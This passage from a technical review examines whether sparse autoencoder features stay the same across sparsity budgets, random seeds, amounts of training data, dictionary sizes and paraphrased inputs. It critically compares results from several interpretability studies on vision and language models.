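The R² of 0.945 is also hard to reconcile with the comparison on shuffled images, where an SAE-FNO with all 32 frequencies and about the same limit on positions reached an R² of only 0.854 on unshuffled images at k = 1,000. The two sets of runs presumably differ in some other setting.

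The table doesn't include the dense SAE. Tolooshams and colleagues show separately that its Hoyer scores shift with k, but they don't report the same variances for it, so it is unclear whether the dense SAE is less stable than a convolutional one with large kernels.

### Whether the same features return at a larger k

A dictionary can keep the same Hoyer scores even if every feature in it changes. For instance, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both score 1, but their cosine similarity is 0. Tolooshams and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that features remain identical as k varies. They measure stability across budgets separately, with a test they call identity consistency.

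The test compares an SAE trained at k = 50, the anchor, with SAEs trained at larger values of k. In each SAE, only features active on at least 1% of the evaluation images count. The result is the share of the anchor's features that have a match under the best-match rule with a threshold of 0.7.

SAE-FNO kept a larger share of the anchor's features than the dense SAE did under TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. The dense SAE's share fell quickly as k rose, while SAE-FNO's stayed fairly constant. Tolooshams and colleagues take this to mean that SAE-FNO keeps a stable core of features and adds new ones as the budget grows. They plot the results without listing the values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

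The matching rules differ between the two designs, however. The dense SAE is scored by ordinary cosine similarity, and SAE-FNO by the highest similarity at any shift of one kernel relative to the other. Suppose the anchor has learned (1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the other SAE has learned (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1). The cosine is 0, so the feature counts as lost for the dense SAE. Shifting the second pattern by three positions gives a similarity of 1, so it counts as kept for SAE-FNO.

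Tolooshams and colleagues justify this by noting that a dense latent can't move its pattern, whereas a convolutional SAE can place a kernel anywhere. That is a fair reason to treat a shifted dense latent as a different latent, but it also means that some of SAE-FNO's advantage comes from the rule. SAE-FNO often learns waves, which are much easier to match when shifts are allowed. Two sets of stripes a quarter of a wavelength apart have a cosine of about 0, but a small shift makes them match. Reporting results for both designs under both rules would show how much of the gap remains.

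The SAEs also use their dictionaries differently, which could affect the result. SAE-FNO represents the images with fewer features than the dense SAE, so its anchor probably has fewer features to match. Each of these features is active on many images, which may make it easier to relearn. The comparison also lacks a second SAE trained at k = 50 from a different seed, so some of the dense SAE's losses could come from retraining rather than from the larger budget.

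The test doesn't include convolutional SAEs with ordinary kernels. For those, the only evidence of stability is that the features' general shape stays similar, which is weaker than evidence that the features themselves return. The inventors of SAE-FNO also made all of these comparisons and chose the anchor, the threshold and the matching rules. An independent test that applied the same rule to every design would be stronger evidence.

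### What shuffling the pixels does and doesn't test

Shuffling the pixels of whole images cost SAE-FNO much of its advantage at small budgets. Tolooshams and colleagues repeated the test on 8 × 8 patches, with each active kernel allowed at about three positions. The table gives the share of variance explained:

| k | Dense SAE | SAE-FNO, 6 frequencies | The same, shuffled | SAE-FNO, all 8 frequencies | The same, shuffled |
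|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.589 | 0.617 | 0.490 | 0.623 | 0.527 |
| 50 | 0.927 | 0.780 | 0.646 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.816 | 0.671 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.819 | 0.673 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Shuffling changed the dense SAE's results by less than 0.01 at every budget. With only the 6 lowest frequencies, SAE-FNO lost about 0.15 at most budgets, and raising k didn't help. Shuffled patches are no longer smooth, so more of their content is in the high frequencies that this SAE can't represent. With all 8 frequencies, SAE-FNO lost 0.096 at k = 10 but only 0.001 at k = 200. Shuffling prevented it from reusing the same pattern at several positions, but a larger budget compensated for this.

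In the unshuffled results, the stable features also come with worse reconstruction. Many of the SAE-FNOs whose small-patch features Tolooshams and colleagues show have 6 frequencies. At k = 50, an SAE-FNO with 6 frequencies explains 0.780 of the variance, compared with 0.927 for the dense SAE, and it never gets much above 0.82. Some of the stability could come from limiting the frequencies, which rules out fine detail, although on whole images the features were even more stable with all the frequencies than with some of them missing.

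Shuffling could also have tested stability directly, but Tolooshams and colleagues report only the variance explained. A dense SAE trained on shuffled pixels should learn the same features with their pixels rearranged, so the Hoyer scores should be the same. SAE-FNO's behavior is harder to predict. If its features kept a constant shape across budgets even on shuffled images, that stability would come from the design and would not be evidence that SAE-FNO had found real structure in the images.

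### Little effect of the penalty in ResNet-50

Results from a trained image classifier seem to conflict with this. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found that varying the L1 penalty had little effect on the features of their SAEs for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

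Melander and colleagues train their SAEs to reconstruct channel contributions instead of the network's activations. For each image, they estimate how much each channel of a layer contributes to the network's score for its top class, then add up these contributions over all positions. The SAE therefore receives one vector per image, with one number per channel. It is dense and has no information about position, and each of its features is a group of channels that tend to drive the network's output together.

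Features learned with L1 penalties of 0, 0.0001 and 0.01 in four layers differed minimally from those of the standard SAE. But the penalty may have had little effect on L0, because a threshold limits the number of active latents even when the penalty is 0. The SAE passes each latent's score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then sets values below the threshold to zero.

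The penalty also probably wasn't meant to limit that number. In the standard SAE, the L1 penalty applies to the dictionary and reduces the number of channels in each feature. In one of their sweeps, Melander and colleagues likewise call it a penalty on the modes, their word for learned features. They don't report L0 for any setting. Since removing the penalty made so little difference, it probably wasn't controlling the sparsity.

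The threshold is a closer equivalent of k. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the raw score a latent needs to be active from 2.2 to 0, which should raise L0 unless the encoder adapts during training. Varying the threshold over this range changed the features moderately, especially in the middle layers. This fits the image-patch results better than the penalty sweep does, but without L0 values we can't tell how much the budget changed.

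Melander and colleagues' method of comparing features would also hide many changes. For each class, they summed all the features whose activity correlated above 0.2 with it, then compared the sums. Suppose the standard SAE has one feature (1, 1, 1, 0) for a class, and another SAE splits it into (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The two sums are identical, so the SAEs would appear to agree perfectly. But the cosine between the original feature and each part is only 0.58, so under a matching rule with a threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would share no features.

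Something like this happened in the study's SAEs for the class "black widow". The number of features related to the class varied with the settings, but the sums remained very similar. The study is therefore good evidence that an SAE finds roughly the same channels for a class under different settings, but much weaker evidence that the individual features stay the same.

### A single penalty in ConvNeXt

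*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the positions separate. The last stage of its ConvNeXt classifier produces a 7 × 7 feature map with 768 channels, so the SAE reconstructs 49 vectors per photograph, using 8,192 latents. Tolooshams and colleagues' results for whole patches don't transfer directly to this design, because a latent doesn't need to store a pattern's location.

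The features correspond only approximately to recognisable parts of aircraft. One latent is mostly active on the fairings under the wings and sometimes on other parts of the fuselage. Another is mostly active on rear landing gear and sometimes near the engines, and its 50 strongest activations all come from Boeing 737s.

The aircraft study uses only one L1 penalty and doesn't report L0, so it can't show whether a different budget would give cleaner features. The penalty seems to have been weak. Its coefficient of 0.01 multiplies the average activation over all 8,192 latents. If the reconstruction error is likewise an average over the 768 channels, this corresponds to a λ of only about 0.0009 in the loss given at the start. The SAE also explained 99.8% of the variance, compared with about 72% for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 40 active latents.

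The two networks differ too much for that comparison to be conclusive, but it raises the possibility that many latents were active at each position. On synthetic data, too large a budget caused some latents to mix features. The mixture of landing gear and engines could have the same cause, or ConvNeXt itself could represent the two parts together. Retraining the SAE with stronger penalties and measuring L0 each time would help distinguish these explanations.

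## Retraining with a different random seed: which features return

An SAE retrained at the same k from a different random seed learns many features that the first run did not, so any comparison between budgets needs same-k retraining as its baseline. This baseline also depends on the budget, since fewer features return in TopK SAEs when k is larger. The drop ranges from modest to nearly total.

### How many features return

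Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Under the strict one-to-one rule, which requires the encoder and decoder pairings to agree, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

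The cosine similarities formed two groups. Some latents had a very close partner in the other SAE, while the rest, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had only a distant one. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added seed, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Orphans can still be easy to describe. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a single training run evidently misses some interpretable features.

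Gerasimov and colleagues estimate a probability of return for each feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64 and 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, and took one as the anchor. For each of the anchor's features, they counted the other SAEs that contained a match under the best-match rule:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other SAEs with a match for feature } i}{95}.$$

A feature is stable if this value is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

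The average p̂ was about 0.75. This is also the expected share of the anchor's features found in a single other SAE, so it can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Their rule also compares encoders, and they used a larger dictionary, a different model and the output of a feedforward block. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Raising k in TopK and other SAEs

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the measurement for several kinds of SAE, all with 16,384 latents on the same layer:

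| SAE | k or L0 | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 61.9% | 5.3% | 0.862 |
| TopK | 48 | 56.0% | 8.0% | 0.882 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| TopK | 80 | 49.9% | 11.8% | 0.902 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 71.6% | 2.8% | 0.876 |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 62.4% | 4.9% | 0.841 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
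| JumpReLU | 93 | 60.2% | 3.8% | 0.902 |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 76.4% | 0.6% | 0.856 |

As k rose from 32 to 80, the share of stable features in TopK SAEs fell by 12 percentage points and the share of unstable ones more than doubled. In JumpReLU SAEs, tripling L0 hardly changed either share, so a larger L0 doesn't always make features much less stable.

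Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. ReLU SAEs fit this description, since they have the most stable features and the worst reconstruction. But the JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 has a third as many unstable features as the TopK SAE with k = 80, even though both explain 90.2% of the variance.

Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the overlap between two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds fell as k rose. Overlap was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at matched sparsity. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, partly because longer training makes absorption worse but increased the overlap.

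The largest drop comes from Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds at each budget and a billion tokens per run. They call a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other runs:

| k | Stable | Dead latents | Active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens |
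|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% | 21.4% |

Dead latents explain part of the collapse at k = 256, since a latent that never activates is unlikely to end up with the same direction in both runs. But only about 16% of the sufficiently active latents were stable. Lim and colleagues also replaced the cosine threshold of 0.7 with one based on chance similarities at each budget. This raised the matching rate at k = 256 to between 12.6% and 15%, still far below the 65.7% to 83.5% at the smaller budgets.

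The activations have 512 dimensions, and k = 256 is half that number. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the largest k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions. The collapse may therefore occur only at very large budgets. More than two thirds of the latents were dead at k = 256, so training may also have gone wrong in ways that a different learning rate or a stronger loss term for dead latents would fix.

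### Two results for the same layer of Pythia-70M

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, also trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds, but found very little stability. Fewer than 2% of active features met the strict one-to-one rule at every budget (k = 40, 80, 150 and 320).

The stricter rule can't explain most of the difference from Lim and colleagues' 64%. Even under a looser rule, which counts a feature as matched if its decoder cosine with any feature of the other SAE is above 0.7, fewer than 10% of features matched. The average best cosine was at most 0.32, compared with 0.79 in Lim and colleagues' runs at k = 64. Two random dictionaries of this size would have an average best cosine of about 0.2.

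Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, at 16,384 latents. Training length could matter more than dictionary size. Of the features that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. Their runs also shared a data order, which probably makes features easier to match. No experiment has varied these settings one at a time between the two designs.

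| TopK study | Latents | Budgets | Matching rule | Effect of a larger k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | several | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Less overlap |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 16,384 | 32 to 80 | Best match, decoder, at least 91 of 95 runs | Stable share falls from 62% to 50% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64 to 256 | Best match, decoder, both other runs | Stable share falls from 64% to 3% |
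| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M | 16,384 | 40 to 320 | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | Below 2% throughout |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows. A feature that returns in 80% of runs would count as stable about 64% of the time under Lim and colleagues' criterion, which requires only two matches, but almost never under Gerasimov and colleagues' criterion. But the studies that found an effect of k agree on its direction. Jedryszek and Crook's results leave almost no room for a decrease, although when they added a penalty on the SAE's weights, the share of features that returned was highest at k = 40, their smallest budget.

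Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the random seed has less influence on which features are learned when the budget is tighter. This fits the synthetic experiments, in which many dictionaries could reconstruct the data equally well when the budget was above the true L0. It also fits Jedryszek and Crook's measurements of c_dec, the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. Without the weight penalty, c_dec fell from 0.043 at k = 40 to 0.035 at k = 320, which is the value for random directions in 512 dimensions.

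A small budget that gives stable features may still give the wrong ones, since different seeds could well arrive at the same mixed latents.

### What stable and unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features by removing some of each from the reconstruction in separate tests. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so removing equal numbers would have been unfair. They instead removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still changed the variance explained much less.

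They then put the reduced reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing many unstable features raised the prediction error modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones raised it much more. The removed features were chosen at random, so a few unstable features could still matter a great deal.

According to a language model's descriptions, unstable features usually respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "wr", while stable features more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 sorted features into the two groups from the descriptions alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

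As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still had high detection scores, so those scores alone wouldn't have shown that the model had learned nothing. But hardly any of the features were stable across seeds.

How often a feature is active is a poor predictor of whether it will return. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to be orphans and the most frequent ones tended to return in every run. At intermediate frequencies, however, many orphans were active more often than latents shared by all runs. Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone predicted stability only slightly better than chance.

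### A subspace can return when its directions do not

An unstable feature may be one of many equally good ways to describe the same part of activation space. The following example, which isn't from the paper, uses two directions in a plane for each run:

| | Run B, 50° | Run B, 150° |
|---|---|---|
| **Run A, 0°** | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| **Run A, 100°** | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the cosines reaches 0.7, so the runs share no features, but each run's two directions span the whole plane. A unit vector at 75° equals 0.43 times run A's first direction plus 0.98 times its second, and it also equals 0.98 times run B's first direction plus 0.43 times its second. Both runs reconstruct it perfectly with two active latents.

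Matching would be easier if the directions in each run were at right angles to each other. In a plane, each direction from one run would then be within 45 degrees of a direction from the other, ignoring signs. Their cosine would be at least 0.71, just enough for a match. This guarantee doesn't hold in higher dimensions, since in four dimensions a direction midway between the four axes has a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

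Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on data with known features. They used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane, and made each input by adding up eight features. SAEs with k = 8 found the 80 features outside the plane almost perfectly with every seed. The features learned for the plane matched the true ones poorly and returned with a probability of only about 0.25, but their replacements occupied a similar subspace from one seed to the next.

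The true features were still partly recoverable. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true features in the plane. Using the cluster centres as decoder directions brought the dictionary much closer to the true features. The method requires knowing how many such features exist, so it tests the explanation but is not yet a way to train SAEs.

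To compare subspaces in GPT-2, researchers found the directions that best summarise the unstable features of one SAE, then measured how much of another SAE's unstable features those directions capture. The directions captured nearly as much in the second SAE as in the first. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one SAE also worked about equally well on another.

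These subspaces are much larger than a plane. The *effective rank*, a count of dimensions weighted by how much a set of directions uses each, was 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features (roughly 450 to 500) and about 80% for stable features. A subspace that covers more than half of the space captures much of almost any set of directions, so the agreement between seeds is less surprising than it would be for a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

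### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to check each feature takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues looked for a way to predict from a single SAE which features would return. The best predictor they found was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary; features with higher crowding were more likely to return.

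They measured predictions with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. At k = 64, crowding alone reached 0.816 and frequency alone 0.610. A classifier that combined crowding and frequency with the average activation, the contribution to reconstruction and two properties of the encoder reached 0.869. At k = 256, the same kind of classifier reached only 0.708 in the run shown above for one anchor seed.

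Features in crowded regions returned more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could learn different features in a crowded region. One possible reason for the result is that crowded regions contain important concepts that the autoencoder must represent in detail in every run.

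Lim and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that crowding only makes accidental matches easier because a crowded feature has many neighbours that could pass the 0.7 threshold. They compared when the matched features were active. At k = 64 and k = 128, the median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its match in another run was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The matched features therefore responded to the same inputs, which a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee.

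The result is also consistent with the evidence for shared subspaces, because a set of unstable features can occupy 450 dimensions without being crowded. But crowding may not be a sign of quality, because latents that mix in the same extra feature could be both crowded and stable.

The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models as on the one it was trained on. On GPT-2 Small it reached 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled its inputs to suit the new model, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's own features. Without rescaling it reached 0.414, worse than guessing. Researchers can therefore avoid retraining every SAE many times, but someone must first train an SAE with several seeds to supply the labels.

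Features that respond to the same inputs can have different effects on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched features by their decoder cosine and by their effect on the output of DINOv2, a vision model. The share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so agreement in one layer may not hold in another.

### More training data and more latents

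Longer training makes more features return, but the gains diminish. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 64 on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable ones kept growing slowly. Lim and colleagues saw large gains from more tokens at k = 64 and k = 128 but almost none at k = 256.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features that matched the reference under the strict one-to-one rule:

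| Model | SAE | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

Reconstruction needed much less data than recovering the same features. For a BatchTopK SAE with k = 80 on Qwen3-8B, the reconstructions preserved 98.4% of the model's predictive performance after 5 million training tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. An SAE can therefore perform almost as well as the reference while containing very few of the same features.

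The table probably doesn't measure stability across seeds. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, and two have the same index in both SAEs. Latents have no fixed order, so this would almost never happen if the SAEs had started from different random weights. The matching indices suggest that the runs used the same seed but different data. If so, SAEs trained with different seeds might share even fewer features.

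The study also doesn't compare two SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens, so it is unclear how close 28.9% is to the best possible result. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs at k = 80 and k = 160 but didn't separate the matches by k, so their results don't show the effect of the budget. ReLU SAEs matched the reference better than BatchTopK SAEs, but some of them had an L0 above 1,000, so the two types weren't compared at equal sparsity.

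Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will approach the same features as one trained on all of it, under four conditions. Both SAEs must have the same objective, the average loss must converge as the data grow, training must approach the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, can achieve that loss. If both bases of the plane give the lowest loss, the last condition fails, and more data won't determine which one an SAE learns. This could be why instability levelled off above zero in Gerasimov and colleagues' longest runs.

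The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results when they made the dictionary four times as large:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
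| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The matching rules may contribute to this disagreement, because a larger dictionary gives the best-match rule more candidates for each feature. However, the two ways of pairing gave similar results at a fixed dictionary size. The layer also matters, since the two layers of Pythia-160M moved in opposite directions. The jump to 46.8% in layer 7 could come from latents that barely trained and stayed close to their random initialization.

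### Keeping the features that return

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by combining features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to return, and trained the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features, even when the features came from only a modest number of runs.

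A dictionary made from the least stable features did worse than a new SAE given the same short training. But the short training also pushed some features of the stable dictionary towards directions that return less often. Unstable directions must therefore help reconstruction a little, or training would not have moved features towards them.

Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty works within a single run by adding the squares of the SAE's weights, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss. With it, about 35% of the active features met the strict rule across seeds, compared with fewer than 2% without it. But most latents died. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so 35% is about 600 features, while 2% of the full dictionary would be about 330. The penalty seems to increase the stable share mostly by removing other features. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about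 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they didn't train one.

They also tested the features by *steering*, adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text and checking whether the text moves towards the feature's concept. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures exclude features that had no valid description, which were 115 of 300 with the penalty. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%, which removes much of the gain.

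### Tying the dictionary to the data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the directions an SAE can learn. They measure stability with the best one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries. If n is the number of latents and π a pairing, the score is

$$\text{Stability}(D,D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

TopK SAEs scored about 0.5 on DINOv2 across four runs that differed only in their seed. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, gives a range of about 0.4 to 0.5 for popular SAEs. Fel and colleagues interpret this to mean that almost half the concepts are replaced, but an average can't establish that. Four features would average 0.5 if two returned exactly and the other two were at right angles to their partners. They would also average 0.5 if each had a cosine of 0.5 with its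 partner, and then none would pass a threshold of 0.7.

In an archetypal SAE, every decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Using every activation vector would be too expensive, so Fel and colleagues first group the data into clusters and use the cluster centres. If the rows of C are the centres and the rows of W are the weights, the dictionary is

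$$D = W C .$$

For instance, with centres at (2, 0) and (0, 2), the SAE can learn the direction (1, 1) by giving each centre a weight of one half, but not (1, −1), because no weighted average of the centres points that way. This restriction rules out many directions that an ordinary SAE might learn from one random seed but not another.

The restriction hurts reconstruction, so a relaxed version adds a small correction:

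$$D = W C + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert_2^2 \le \delta .$$

A small δ was enough to match an ordinary TopK SAE's reconstruction while keeping most of the gain in stability. Fel and colleagues compared their method with five existing ones on four vision models, at five sparsity levels each. Older dictionary learning methods were more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed the activations less well. Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as the older methods and reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary SAEs. The researchers plotted stability against reconstruction without isolating the effect of k, so their results neither support nor contradict the decline in TopK SAEs for language models.

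The restriction can also make mixed features return across seeds. Suppose f0 appears alone or together with f1, f1 never appears alone, and the two have equal magnitudes. Every average of the data then contains at least as much f0 as f1, so an archetypal SAE can't learn f1 by itself, whatever the seed. The closest direction it can learn has a cosine of 0.71 with f1. The relaxed version can move closer to f1, but only as far as δ allows.

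In Fel and colleagues' tests of the features themselves, the relaxed SAE did better than ordinary SAEs. It separated objects more accurately in images that combined several of them, and its directions were closer to those that an image classifier uses for its classes. These benefits may not extend to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with archetypal SAEs on text.

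## Rewording the input: which features stay active

A feature that an SAE learns with every seed can still become inactive when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that this happened more often in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 as k grew. An earlier study that used a different test found instead that features became more reliable as L0 grew.

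### Feature sensitivity

*Feature sensitivity* is the probability that a latent that is active on a text is also active on a paraphrase of it. If Aᵢ(x) is 1 when latent i is active on text x and 0 otherwise, the latent's sensitivity is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\;\Pr_{x'\sim \text{Para}(x)}\big[A_i(x')=1\big].$$

Suppose a latent is active on two texts with three paraphrases each. If it stays active on all three paraphrases of one text but only one paraphrase of the other, its sensitivity is the average of 1 and 1/3, or 0.67.

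GPT-4o rewrote short passages of web text, and Huang and colleagues checked by hand that the rewrites kept the meaning. They used 148 pairs of original and rewritten passages to compare methods (the validation set) and set aside another 1,712 for a final test (the held-out set).

They trained their SAEs on single-token vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. But for the sensitivity test, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a passage, up to 64, and gave the SAE only that average. The average is unlike any input in the SAE's training data, and a latent that responds to a single word may not be active on it.

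They then grouped the latents by how often they were active on single tokens. The counts are for an SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128:

| Group | Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.5% to 5% | 2,599 |
| Medium | 5% to 50% | 511 |
| Common | at least 50% | 24 |

The averages exclude another 8,758 latents that were active on less than 0.5% of tokens. The "rare" latents are therefore more active than about three quarters of the dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, even the stable features were active on only 0.44% of tokens on average, so many of them would be too inactive to count as "rare" here.

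### Budget against dictionary size

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three budgets, using three seeds for each. Each value in the table is the average sensitivity of rare features over nine SAEs:

| Budget | Sensitivity | Dictionary size | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

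Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while dictionary size made a difference of at most 1.9 points. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 in the largest dictionary.

The sensitivity values depend heavily on the texts, so comparisons are of little use unless the texts are the same. SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 128 scored 0.585 on the validation set and 0.467 on the held-out set, a difference almost as large as the effect of k.

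In Huang and colleagues' results, medium features lost about as much sensitivity as rare ones, although they describe the loss as specific to rare features. Between an SAE with 3,072 latents and k = 32 and one with 12,288 latents and k = 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.683 to 0.617 for medium ones. It stayed high only for common features, falling from 0.998 to 0.956. A latent that is active on most tokens will often be active on a paraphrase whatever the text is about.

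Longer training also made rare features much less sensitive. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, their sensitivity was 0.793 after 200,000 tokens, 0.748 after 1 million and 0.585 after 10 million. The full set of combinations used 10 million tokens, a hundredth of what Lim and colleagues used for each SAE, so the effect of k could be larger or smaller in a fully trained SAE.

The checks on other models don't isolate the effect of the sparsity budget. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.987 to 0.929 when k rose from 32 to 128, but the dictionary also became four times as large. On Gemma 2 9B, sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, with k fixed at 64.

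### Two ways for a latent to drop out

In a TopK SAE, a latent can drop out because another latent overtakes it or because its own score is no longer positive. The following invented example has k = 3:

| Latent | Text 1 | Paraphrase of text 1 | Text 2 | Paraphrase of text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

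On text 1, the SAE selects A, B and C. On the paraphrase, C's score falls by only 0.03, but D overtakes it, so C's activation drops from 0.52 to zero. On text 2, C is still third after the rewording, so the SAE still selects it, but its score is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

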